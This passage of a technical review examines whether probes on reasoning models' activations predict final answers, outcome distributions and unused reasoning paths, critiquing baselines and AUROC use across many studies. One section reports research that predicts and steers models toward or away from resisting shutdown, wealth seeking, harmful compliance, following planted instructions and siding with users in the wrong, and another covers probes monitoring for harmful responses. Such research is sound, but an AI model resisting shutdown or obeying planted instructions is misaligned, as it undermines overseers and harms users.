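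They tried to predict the answer the model gave in that one run, rather than the distribution of answers over many runs. This is harder when the outcome is still open, but the attention probe's score shows that the outcome was settled on most of these questions. The single-token probe failed, which suggests that no fixed direction in the activations represents "the answer will be B" across questions. If the same is true of Llama 3.2, the low loss that Zur and colleagues found probably depended on features specific to their ten problems.

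The attention probe's success still gives some support to the broader claim. With no further training, it identified DeepSeek-R1's answer on 67.8% of questions from GPQA-Diamond, a harder science benchmark. The activations contained information about the coming answer in a form that carried over to new questions, though it was spread over many tokens. Linear probes on single activations can also be tested on whole tasks held out of training. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes doing this for AI agents, with random noise and shuffled labels as negative controls.

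### Gemma as a reader of Llama's text

The 0.08-nat gap between the two probes is the main evidence that Llama's activations contain more information than the text does. This interpretation assumes that Gemma and Llama extract the same meaning from the text, which Zur and colleagues justify by saying that both are capable models.

However, other differences between Gemma and Llama could explain the gap. Gemma has about a fifth fewer parameters, and its activations have 2,304 components to Llama's 3,072, so its probe has less information to use. It also divides text into tokens differently, and the researchers do not explain how they matched positions between the two models. Gemma was trained on different data and may be worse at algebra, so it might not recognize, as a stronger model would, that "Loss = CP - SP" was a mistake and that Llama's answer was now likely to be wrong. If a larger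 model such as Llama 3.1 8B could predict $o_t$ from the same text with a loss of 0.11 or less, the gap would be due to how well each model understands the text. Comparing models in this way is a reasonable test in principle, but it needs more than a single smaller model.

The later layers provide better support for Zur and colleagues. The gap in loss between Gemma and Llama widened towards the output, whereas one might expect a similar gap at every depth if Gemma were merely worse at processing the text. The widening fits the idea that late layers prepare a model's own next output, in which case Gemma's late layers would be of little use for predicting Llama's.

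But Llama's next move includes its next-token probabilities, which are part of $o_t$ by definition. If Llama has a 70% chance of writing "loss" and a 30% chance of writing "profit", and each word nearly settles the answer, the outcome distribution is also close to 70/30. A probe that picked up only these two probabilities from Llama's late layers would do well at the fork, and Gemma's activations would not contain them. Llama's own activations would then have a real advantage, but it would show only that Llama represents the tokens it might produce, which is trivially true of every model. Ruling this out would require a baseline that used Llama's next-token probabilities or the answer Llama gives when interrupted, and the experiment had neither.

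In the body of the paper, Zur and colleagues write cautiously that Llama's activations "may carry information" beyond what the output tokens provide. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they move from outcome distributions to "the space of possible paths".

### Answer letters and the routes to them

The probe was built to predict the probability of each answer letter, so even perfect accuracy would show only that these probabilities can be predicted from the activations. It would not reveal the steps leading to an answer, or distinguish between different ways of reaching the same one, including a lucky guess.

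Some questions may not have clearly separate reasoning paths. On the retrovirus question, the model went through options A to D in order, called A and C "not ideal", described B as "a good approach, but", and chose D. It could have written nearly the same sentences and chosen B at the end.

Multiple-choice questions make it harder to look for the content of an unchosen path, because the prompt already lists the answers. "3% profit" was an option on the book problem, so an activation just before "loss" could encode it simply because it was in the prompt. Finding an intermediate result that the question does not state, such as the 0.75 difference between the cost price and the new selling price, would be much better evidence, but Zur and colleagues did not test for one.

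## Predicting what a reasoning model would do if it ran again

Zur and colleagues apparently trained and tested their probe on the same ten problems. Larger experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover more models and test on problems left out of training. Some predict the answer the current run will reach. Others predict how often each outcome would occur if the model ran many more times, and only these directly concern paths the model did not take.

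Suppose that at some point in the book problem, 70% of continuations end in a profit and 30% in a loss, and the actual run ends in a loss. A probe that predicted "profit" was wrong about this run, but one that predicted 70/30 was right about the distribution. No predictor that reads only the prefix can be right about how a run will end more than 70% of the time, because the random draws that decide it have not happened yet. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call a right answer a "fragile success" if it was not the most likely answer at the end of the reasoning, and a wrong answer a "stochastic miss" if the right answer was the most likely one.

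A probe can learn the odds even if it only ever sees one answer per prefix. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $q$ that the probe gave to the actual answer, the average loss at a prefix is

$$-\sum_a o_t(a) \ln q(a) = H(o_t) + \mathrm{KL}(o_t \,\|\, q)$$

which is lowest when $q$ equals the outcome distribution $o_t$. But a good score on single answers does not show that the probe has learned it. Suppose a probe gives "profit" a probability of 70% at 100 prefixes, and 70 of the runs end in a profit. The outcome may have been open at every prefix. Or it may have been settled at every prefix, with 70 runs certain to end in a profit and 30 in a loss, and the probe could not tell which were which. The probe is equally well calibrated in both cases, and one has to rerun the model to find out which is true.

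### The answer of the current run

Some properties of a response can be predicted from a model's activations before it starts writing. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2025) trained small nonlinear probes on the prompt activations of eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted the response's length, its number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would introduce, and which option the model would choose after explaining itself. Their predictions were better than chance, including on a different dataset for the same task. For two properties, the animal and whether an answer would be correct, the probes' accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

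Dong and colleagues call this planning, but their models always took the most likely token, so each prompt had only one possible response. If a model would introduce an owl in 40% of sampled stories and a rabbit in 35%, the probe might learn to predict only "owl". Dong and colleagues leave predicting whole distributions to future work.

Probes can also track the model's expected answer through a chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, their attention probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts were less than half as common per step in these responses as in the others. On a question about Python 3, the probability the probe gave to an answer that would have been right for Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the difference between the versions came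 up in the chain of thought, and both the model's text and the probe's prediction changed.

In the Python example, a probe decoded an answer that the model later abandoned. That answer was the likely outcome at the time, so the example is not evidence that the model stored an alternative. Interrupting the model and asking for its answer also worked well from the start on MMLU. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, both the probe and interruption began near chance and improved gradually.

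A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it reads the activations. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful final response. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720, while probes that took each feature's maximum over all tokens so far reached 0.925. The last-token probes' output changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three language models that judged the reasoning text scored between 0.66 and 0.88, but they were not trained on this task. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the answer predicted its correctness better than word counts did, but a language model fine-tuned on the text did about as well as the activations.

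### Estimating the odds after every sentence

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* describes one of the largest attempts to predict how a model would behave over many runs. The researchers studied six behaviours in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. They used two-option multiple-choice questions to test whether the model preferred a smaller immediate reward, sought wealth or resisted shutdown. For the other three behaviours, they let the model write freely and checked whether it complied with a harmful request, followed an instruction planted in its input, or sided with a user whom most people had judged to be in the wrong.

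They sampled ten responses to each prompt, cut each response after every sentence, and sampled ten continuations from each cut (thirty for the DeepSeek model). They labelled each cut with the share of its continuations that showed the behaviour. The ten original responses differed in outcome for between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and behaviour.

In one example, the DeepSeek model complied with a request in 70% of continuations when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". Each opening had thirty continuations, so the gap is about two and a half standard errors. This is suggestive, but the researchers picked the example to illustrate the effect.

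They then trained a linear probe to predict these shares from a single activation at the end of each sentence, using 100 prompts per behaviour for training and another 100 for testing. The average error was about 20 to 30 percentage points on the multiple-choice behaviours and usually 10 to 20 on the others. In all 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probe had a clearly lower error than a baseline that always predicted the average share. Nonlinear probes were only a few points better.

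Part of the error comes from the labels. If the true chance is 50%, even a perfect predictor would miss a label based on ten continuations by 12 points on average, and a label based on thirty by 7. Even so, a predictor with an error of 25 points cannot distinguish a 50% chance from a 75% chance.

The researchers also checked whether the probe put the behaviour on the correct side of 50%. It did so between 64% and 91% of the time across the 24 combinations, and more than 70% in 20 of them. These figures are hard to compare because some behaviours are rare. Gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its responses, so always predicting "no" would probably be right about nine times in ten.

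A probe could also beat the average share without any information about the reasoning. In the combination with the most consistent outcomes, 77% of prompts had the same outcome in all ten responses. A probe could do well on such prompts just by recognising which kinds of request the model usually refuses. The study has no baseline that uses only the prompt or the text. The reported errors also cover every sentence, including those in the final answer, where the outcome is often already visible. So the results show that activations predict the odds on new prompts, but not how well they do so where the outcome is still undecided.

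The researchers also trained a probe only on activations from final answers. It predicted future behaviour much worse than the original probe in the early and middle parts of the reasoning, but about as well once the answer had begun. They conclude that models have separate "prediction features", which they say capture the model's intentions. But activations in the middle of reasoning differ from those in a final answer in many ways, so a probe trained on one kind may simply fail on the other. The original probe could also be detecting signs in the text that compliance or refusal is likely, rather than an intention.

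### Steering by writing the alternatives out

The researchers used their predictions to steer the models without changing any activations. At each step, the model wrote ten candidates for the next sentence. A nonlinear probe estimated, from the activation after each candidate, how likely the behaviour had become. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest or lowest estimate.

The method often had a large effect. The DeepSeek model preferred the smaller immediate reward in 46% of its normal responses, and the method lowered this to 5% or raised it to 89%. Other behaviours changed less. QwQ-32B followed planted instructions in 86% of its normal responses, and the method could only lower this to 78% or raise it to 93%.

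Adding a difference-in-means vector to the activations sometimes had a stronger effect than choosing among candidate sentences, especially on QwQ-32B, but it damaged the text more often. On gpt-oss-20b, it ruined almost all responses for three of the behaviours. Choosing among candidate sentences usually left the format intact, although 18% of gpt-oss-20b's responses were unusable when this method pushed the model towards wealth seeking.

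These results are good evidence that the probe can rank possible next steps. Choosing a sentence that favours the behaviour makes it only slightly more likely, but the effect adds up over many sentences. Choosing between just two candidates per step changed the behaviour noticeably.

The method gets information about an alternative only by having the model write it, though. On the book problem, the model would write one sentence that calculates a profit and another that calculates a loss. The method would then run the model on both and compare the resulting activations, without using the activation from before either sentence. Successful steering therefore does not show that the model had computed where both sentences led before it wrote one. A classifier that read only the candidate sentences might also have worked, but the researchers did not try one.

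### Would the same answer come back?

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, approached the problem from the other end. They took one finished run, including its prompt, reasoning and answer, and predicted how often the model would give the same answer if it started again. They ran the model ten times on each prompt. If $c_i$ of the $n$ valid runs gave the same answer as run $i$, the rerun consistency of that run is

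$$\ell_i = \frac{c_i - 1}{n - 1}$$

If seven of ten runs answer "true" and three answer "false", each "true" run matches six of the other nine, for a consistency of 0.67, and each "false" run matches two of the other nine, for a consistency of 0.22.

The forecaster is a copy of the model under study with a small added network, the prediction head, that combines information from all tokens into one number. The copy and the head were trained together. The main model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and the comparison was repeated on Qwen3.5-2B. The tasks were checking claims against evidence from Wikipedia (FEVEROUS), logic puzzles with true-or-false answers (RuleTaker), and maths word problems (TreeCut). The Qwen comparison omits TreeCut because the model's reasoning on it was too long.

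GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and also estimated the consistency, but without any training on the task. A simpler baseline used the probability that the original model had assigned to its final answer. The table gives rank correlations with the true consistency, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Predictor | OLMo, all tasks | OLMo, FEVEROUS | OLMo, RuleTaker | OLMo, TreeCut | Qwen, two tasks |
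|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.571 | 0.580 | 0.627 | 0.140 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.607 | 0.069 | −0.043 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.537 | 0.245 | 0.058 | 0.224 |
| Probability of the final answer | 0.129 | 0.495 | 0.057 | 0.098 | 0.206 |

The forecaster has a large overall lead on OLMo, but on individual tasks its lead is large only for the logic puzzles. Claude did slightly better than the forecaster on FEVEROUS, and no method did well on the maths problems. The forecaster also generalised poorly to new kinds of task, probably because it had learned signs of uncertainty specific to each type of problem. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its correlation was between 0.005 and 0.242. Further training on the third task raised this to between 0.193 and 0.539.

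Rerun consistency reveals little about the content of the runs that did not happen. In the example, the seven "true" runs would each have a consistency of 0.67 whatever other answers the remaining three had given. Because the measure counts restarts from the prompt, it also doesn't locate the point where the runs separated.

### Information that a reader has to compute

Levy and colleagues then changed parts of the OLMo forecaster to see which ones mattered:

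| Version of the forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Full version | 0.568 |
| Same network, starting from random weights | 0.477 |
| OLMo unchanged, only the prediction head trained | 0.475 |
| Prompt only | 0.348 |
| Prompt and answer, without the reasoning | 0.316 |

They conclude that good performance requires both starting from OLMo's weights and training the whole network. Training only the head is closest to an ordinary probe because it leaves OLMo's activations unchanged. It did reasonably well, so those activations contain some usable information about other runs. But it did no better than a network that started with random weights and learned everything from the training runs. On a second task, predicting how removing part of the prompt would change the answer, training only the head reached 0.245, compared with 0.723 for the full version.

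One explanation is that the full forecaster computes something OLMo does not compute while reasoning. Its weights are trained for this purpose, so it might learn from finished text that, for example, a certain kind of hesitation on a logic puzzle tends to precede an unstable answer. It could then make a prediction from the run that was not available in OLMo's activations. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the fine-tuned network belongs to a much more powerful set of predictors than a linear probe does, so its success is weaker evidence that the information was easy to read.

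The activations may also have contained the information in a form the small head could not extract. The training set had only 3,825 prompts, with five runs each, and the signal may be spread over many layers. The experiment also does not show that OLMo's own weights were needed, because the only other starting point tested was random weights. A different pretrained model of similar size might have done just as well. Levy and colleagues trained each version once and treat the differences as descriptive. The 95% interval for the main forecaster runs from 0.476 to 0.657, so the gap between it and the head-only version is uncertain.

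The prompt-only version of the forecaster achieved a correlation of 0.348, higher than the roughly 0.31 that GPT-5.4 and Claude each achieved with access to the whole run. Some of the full forecaster's advantage over those models must therefore come from having learned which problems give unstable answers. However, the reasoning text also helped, since performance dropped substantially without it.

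Levy and colleagues got little of this information by asking OLMo directly. When they showed the model one of its finished runs and asked how stable the answer was, the correlation between its replies and the actual stability was −0.03. The correlation rose to 0.16 when they presented the run as OLMo's own earlier message.

If a model's chance of solving a problem depends on reasoning it has not done yet, that chance should be harder to predict from the prompt when the model will reason for longer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, using linear probes to predict how often GPT-OSS-20B would solve competition maths problems. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.58 at the low reasoning setting, 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. But a baseline using only the words of the problem also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25,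 so the success rate became harder to predict with either method.

Noise may explain part of the decline. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each success rate from five runs of this model. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of solving it in all five runs, which makes that problem hard to distinguish from one it always solves. This matters more when a model nearly always solves many of the problems.

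*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) tries to forecast a model's activations during a response, rather than only its success rate. The researchers sampled four Qwen3.5-9B responses to each of 500,000 chat prompts and averaged the activations over each response. They then trained networks to predict these averages from the activations on the prompt. The best point forecasts explained up to 88% of the variation between prompts. Another network predicted which prompts would produce the most varied responses, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

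An average over a whole response keeps general features such as topic or style but loses the order of the steps. The forecasts also do not clearly separate one alternative from another. He and Jiralerspong compared a bell-shaped distribution, which can only spread out around one centre, with a more flexible model that can represent several clusters. The bell-shaped version was slightly more accurate on new prompts from the same source. The flexible version was better on two other sets of prompts, but only by about 2% to 3%. If the networks had recovered distinct alternative responses, one might expect the flexible version to have a clearer advantage.

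He and Jiralerspong also gave their networks prompt activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, in place of those from the model being predicted. The networks predicted the responses of Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as they did with each model's own activations. They therefore relied mostly on information that another capable model could also extract from the prompt.

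## Whether a model's own activations say more than the problem and the text

A probe can predict how a model's runs will end simply by recognising hard problems. AUROC, the usual measure of such predictions, does not show whether it has done so. For a probe that predicts success, AUROC compares every successful run with every failed run, including runs on different problems, and measures how often the successful run gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

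*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives the example of two programming tasks that an AI agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor never looks at the runs and gives each one its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs:

| Successful run | Failed run | Number of pairs | Points |
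|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.90 overall but 0.50 within either task, where every pair is a tie. Two equally large groups of problems with success rates of 90% and 10% give the same figures.

In general, the overall score is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{overall}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

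$w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same problem. It is 18% in the example, but it shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. In a set of 5,000 runs on 500 tasks, it was about 0.07%. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that $w$ is zero when each problem has only one run. In that case, an overall AUROC, however high, cannot show that a probe detects anything about the particular run.

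A problem's difficulty is still relevant to the paths a model did not take. Before the first token, the success rate is the distribution of final answers grouped into right and wrong, so a probe that estimates it accurately also predicts how often other runs would end in a right answer. But the probe can do this without any information about how the reasoning so far has changed the odds.

A low score within problems can also mislead. Suppose that at some point half the runs on a problem have a 60% chance of success and the other half have 40%. A probe that predicted these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.60, because the outcomes still depend on later random draws. Before the first token, all runs have the same activations, so no probe can score above 0.50. Resampling is the better test because it shows whether a probe's predictions follow the outcome distribution as it changes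 within a text.

### Probes on agents and reasoning models

The agent study trained linear probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each with ten recorded attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. The researchers replayed the first one, three, five or ten turns of a run and predicted its outcome from the activation at the last token. Among attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one configuration was clearly above chance, at 0.551.

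Across tasks, three simple features (the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best Laguna probe at every checkpoint, by 0.029 to 0.093. Within tasks, the same features scored only 0.502 to 0.503. The activations also encoded run length and the identity of the code repository almost perfectly, so information about the task was easily available to the probes.

The probing method scored 1.000 when the researchers planted a feature that encoded the outcome, which shows that the method worked. For Laguna, the data rule out an early within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but a weak signal of 0.53 remains possible. More information appears later in a run. In a separate set of runs by Llama 3 models, predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour improved from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

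Bulut found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, using 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 problems. After four tokens, a probe on the model's activations predicted success with an overall AUROC of 0.849. But when it compared attempts at the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, its AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested up to token 512. The success rate of a problem's other 255 attempts, which uses nothing from the run itself, had an overall AUROC of 0.981. The probe's overall AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 32, so it had probably detected information about the prompt that faded from the activations as the model wrote.

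The activations did contain some information about individual runs. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training a new probe, it reached 0.556 within problems at token 32. Most of the signal came from three problems with few failures, where probes fitted to each problem separately scored 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, which suggests that the model had answered without much reasoning on those runs. Early activations showed which kind of path the model had taken, although the first four tokens of text may have shown it too.

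Predicting which answer a run will give raises a similar problem. If a model answers B in nine of ten runs on a question, a probe that has learned only the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the question would expose this. Length needs a separate check, because Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found that longer chains of thought mechanically change the path that activations trace. A link between that path and difficulty remained after they corrected for length.

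### Reading the same question with another model

Another test is to predict a model's success from a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) divide the information in an activation into public and private. Public information, such as the topic of a question, is available to any model that reads the question. Private information depends on the particular model, such as whether it has recalled a fact.

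One study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. For each model, it trained probes to predict, from activations at the end of the question, whether the model's answer would be right. One probe used the model's own activations, and others used those of different models reading the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no advantage over other models' activations in maths, and gave a clear advantage on factual questions only for Gemma. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other models would be right.

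This does not rule out private information, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma knows an answer, they also help predict whether Llama knows it. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by scoring the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

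A model's own activations gave better predictions than outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, in a version of the comparison that also included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as an outside reader. The paper's headline figure of about 5% is the share of the outside probes' gap to a perfect score that this advantage closes. This implies that the outside probes scored close to 0.5 on these questions, so a model's own activations were only slightly better than guessing. At the best layer, the advantage reached 0.081.

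The selection of questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. When only one of two models is right, a signal that Gemma knows the answer predicts that Llama does not. An outside probe that had learned to rely on this signal would be wrong more often on these questions. But the signal would be private information about Gemma, so the gap is still evidence that such information exists.

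In maths, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage at any depth, and the outside probes usually did better on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems. The GSM1K results are imprecise because the set had only 142 to 216 questions on which two models disagreed. On factual questions, the advantage began about 25% to 40% of the way through the layers and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts.

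This makes a factual fork, such as the one between Robin Tunney and Mia Sara, a more promising place to look for private information than the book problem. The evidence is indirect because the probes predicted whether one answer would be correct before the model wrote anything. Zur and colleagues found that Llama's own activations worked better than Gemma's on maths problems, but Ashuach and colleagues used a stricter test, with the best of several outside models as the comparison.

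### Activations against text

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They studied which steps in a chain of thought a model needs to reach the right answer. For five reasoning models, they took correct solutions to maths problems and tried removing steps one at a time. They left a step out only if the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and the shortened text remained plausible for the model.

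The order of removal affects how many steps can be removed. One version ranked steps by their influence on later ones, using the model's gradients to measure how much a small change in one step would alter the probabilities of later steps. A second version used a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, and a third used a random order. The gradient ranking left 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set, while Gemini's ranking left 31% to 43%.

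But the random order left 22% to 33%, beating Gemini in all ten comparisons and the gradients in one. It had an advantage because it could try to remove every step, while the other methods first selected a subset. Even so, Gemini's poor result makes it a weak measure of how much information the text contains.

The researchers then trained a small nonlinear probe to classify steps as necessary or removable. Given activations from all layers, averaged over the tokens of a step, it was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini, with no training on the task, scored at most 60%. Classifiers trained on the text are a fairer comparison, and they did better than Gemini but worse than the activation probe. One of them, a fine-tuned language model called ModernBERT, was also given the earlier reasoning. The labels came from the gradient method, which could favour a probe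 on activations, so Nikankin and colleagues also ran a check with other labels. They left out steps of intermediate status, which probably made the task easier.

Probes on other models' activations did about as well when those models read the same reasoning, so the information was public in Ashuach and colleagues' terms. The result shows that a capable reasoning model extracts something from the text that weaker readers miss, but not that it has private access to its own future. Detecting that a step is important is also different from detecting what its alternatives contain. The probe might flag the word "loss" in the book problem as decisive without any information about the calculation that would have followed from "profit".

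### What decoding leaves open

The probe may have learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can predict only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

They applied this to probes that predicted parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe did almost as well on the real labels, at 97.2%, but scored only 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence of what ELMo represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research,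 still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

A similar control for Zur and colleagues' probe would keep Llama's activations but replace the real outcome distributions with invented ones, for example by giving each text two random distributions and switching from one to the other at a random token. If a new probe predicted these almost as well at held-out tokens, the low loss on the real data would mostly reflect similarity between neighbouring tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a related control. Its probes predicted which activations from a chain of thought would produce a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations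 at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 on the Llama model tested and 0.263 on the Qwen model.

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity, because it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. In their view, probing estimates how much information a representation $R$ carries about a property $T$, and any probe gives a lower bound:

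$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The last term is the probe's average loss, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. Instead of restricting the probe, they compare the representation with a simplified version of it, $c(R)$, and measure the gain:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

For parts of speech, they compared the language model BERT with a simple representation of each word on its own. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For a probe of unchosen paths, $c(R)$ could be the model's next-token probabilities. A positive gain would show that the activation predicts the outcome distribution better than those probabilities do.

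The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that Llama's activations and Gemma's both identify the text, so with unlimited training data a probe on Gemma could learn how Llama's runs end. Private information can therefore only mean information that is easier to extract from the model's own activations, given a particular kind of probe and limited data.

Even information that is easy to extract may have no role in the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, but a probe could still decode it from one model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the models' initial word representations. When similar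 models trained on ordinary data started from random word representations, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Pretrained language models contain many features that don't help solve the problem at hand. A probe might recover an unchosen answer, such as "3% profit", from the activations because the option appears in the prompt or because it can be inferred by eliminating the chosen answer. Neither would require the model to have explored the other path.

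Removal tests check whether the model uses the information a probe decodes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) removed the directions that linear probes used to decode a grammatical property, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much BERT's performance fell when that property was removed. In the toy activation (0.85, 2) from the start of the report, where the probe uses only the first component, removal would give (0, 2) and the probe would output 50% profit. As with steering, we would need to generate text to see whether the model's answers changed.

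For an unchosen path, the timing of the removal matters. Before the fork, the direction that predicts "profit" may also set the probability of writing that word, so removing it would change the answers for a trivial reason. After the model has written "loss", researchers could remove the trace of the profit calculation and see whether the model became less likely to correct itself. They would also need to remove random directions for comparison, since any removal can damage the model. A null result would be inconclusive, because the information could survive in nonlinear form or at earlier tokens that the model can still attend to.

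### Prediction without interpretation

A probe can be useful even if it only measures difficulty. Bulut notes that difficulty signals can help decide which model should handle a problem. A probe that predicts outcome distributions on new problems could also help researchers choose where to resample, whether or not the model uses the information the probe picks up.

A prediction's usefulness depends on the decision it informs. In simulations based on recorded runs, the agent study chose which tasks to attempt using another model's past success rates, without any activations. With a fixed token budget, this solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as attempting them in turn. Stopping individual runs early required much better information about the run itself. On the Laguna tasks, early stopping began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, while the early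 monitors in the study reached 0.50 to 0.55.

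## Unused routes in models trained on graph search

For most reasoning problems, nobody can list the paths a model might have taken, so researchers measure answer letters or success rates instead. On a graph with two correct routes from start to goal, the unused path can be identified exactly, because it is the correct route the model doesn't write. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on such graphs and measured how much information the activations contained about the unused route before the model began its answer.

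### Two correct routes and a dead end

Take a graph with nine edges:

| Path | Edges |
|---|---|
| Correct route | 1–5, 5–9, 9–2 |
| Correct route | 1–14, 14–6, 6–2 |
| Dead end | 1–20, 20–11, 11–17 |

The task is to get from node 1 to node 2. The model receives only a shuffled list of edges, "9 2, 20 1, 6 14, 1 5, 11 17, 2 6, 5 9, 14 1, 20 11:", and has to write "1 5 9 2" or "1 14 6 2". If it writes "1 5 9 2", the unused route is "1 14 6 2", and the dead end "1 20 11 17" is a decoy for comparison.

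Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built their graphs on this plan and added random side branches. Correct routes had two intermediate nodes in the short version of the task and four in the long version. The decoys also started at node 1 and were as long as the correct routes, but they shared no other node with them and did not end at node 2. All labels except 1 and 2 changed at random from graph to graph, so a model could not memorise routes.

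Each model had 12 layers and was trained on 16 million graphs. Some were trained with next-token prediction and others with multi-token prediction, in which an extra output head also predicted the token after the next one.

### Compressing activations into codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided ordinary probes, partly because a flexible probe can learn the task itself. They also object that a probe's error depends on how hard its target is to predict. In their example, $X$ is a random number, one target is always zero, and another equals $X$ half the time and is zero otherwise. A probe given $X$ predicts the constant target perfectly, although $X$ carries no information about it, and makes errors on the other target, although $X$ carries a lot of information about it. This is a good reason not to compare raw errors, but measuring the improvement over a baseline without access to $X$ solves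 the problem, because that baseline would also predict the constant target perfectly.

Their own method compresses the activations with a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An encoder network turns all the activations on the prompt, from every layer but the last, into one short vector $r$. The VQ-VAE then replaces $r$ with the nearest of $K$ stored vectors, called the codebook:

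$$k^* = \arg\min_{k} \lVert r - e_k \rVert^2$$

If the codebook contained only (0, 0) and (1, 1), a vector of (0.8, 0.7) would become (1, 1), and its code would be 2. A decoder network estimates the original activations from the stored vector alone, and training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder to reduce the error. For the short graphs, the method reduces about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes.

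The encoder is trained without route labels, so it can't learn to extract routes specifically, as a probe can. It keeps information about a route only if that information is among the larger differences between activations on different prompts. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a successful probe, which might detect a weak signal.

For short paths, a separate VQ-VAE assigned each whole path one of 512 codes. The researchers then counted how often each activation code occurred together with each path code, and calculated the mutual information:

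$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero when the codes are independent and grows as one code becomes a better guide to the other. Suppose there are only two activation codes, A and B, and two path codes, X and Y, and the counts over 100 graphs are:

| Activation code | Unused route X | Unused route Y | Decoy X | Decoy Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
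| B | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

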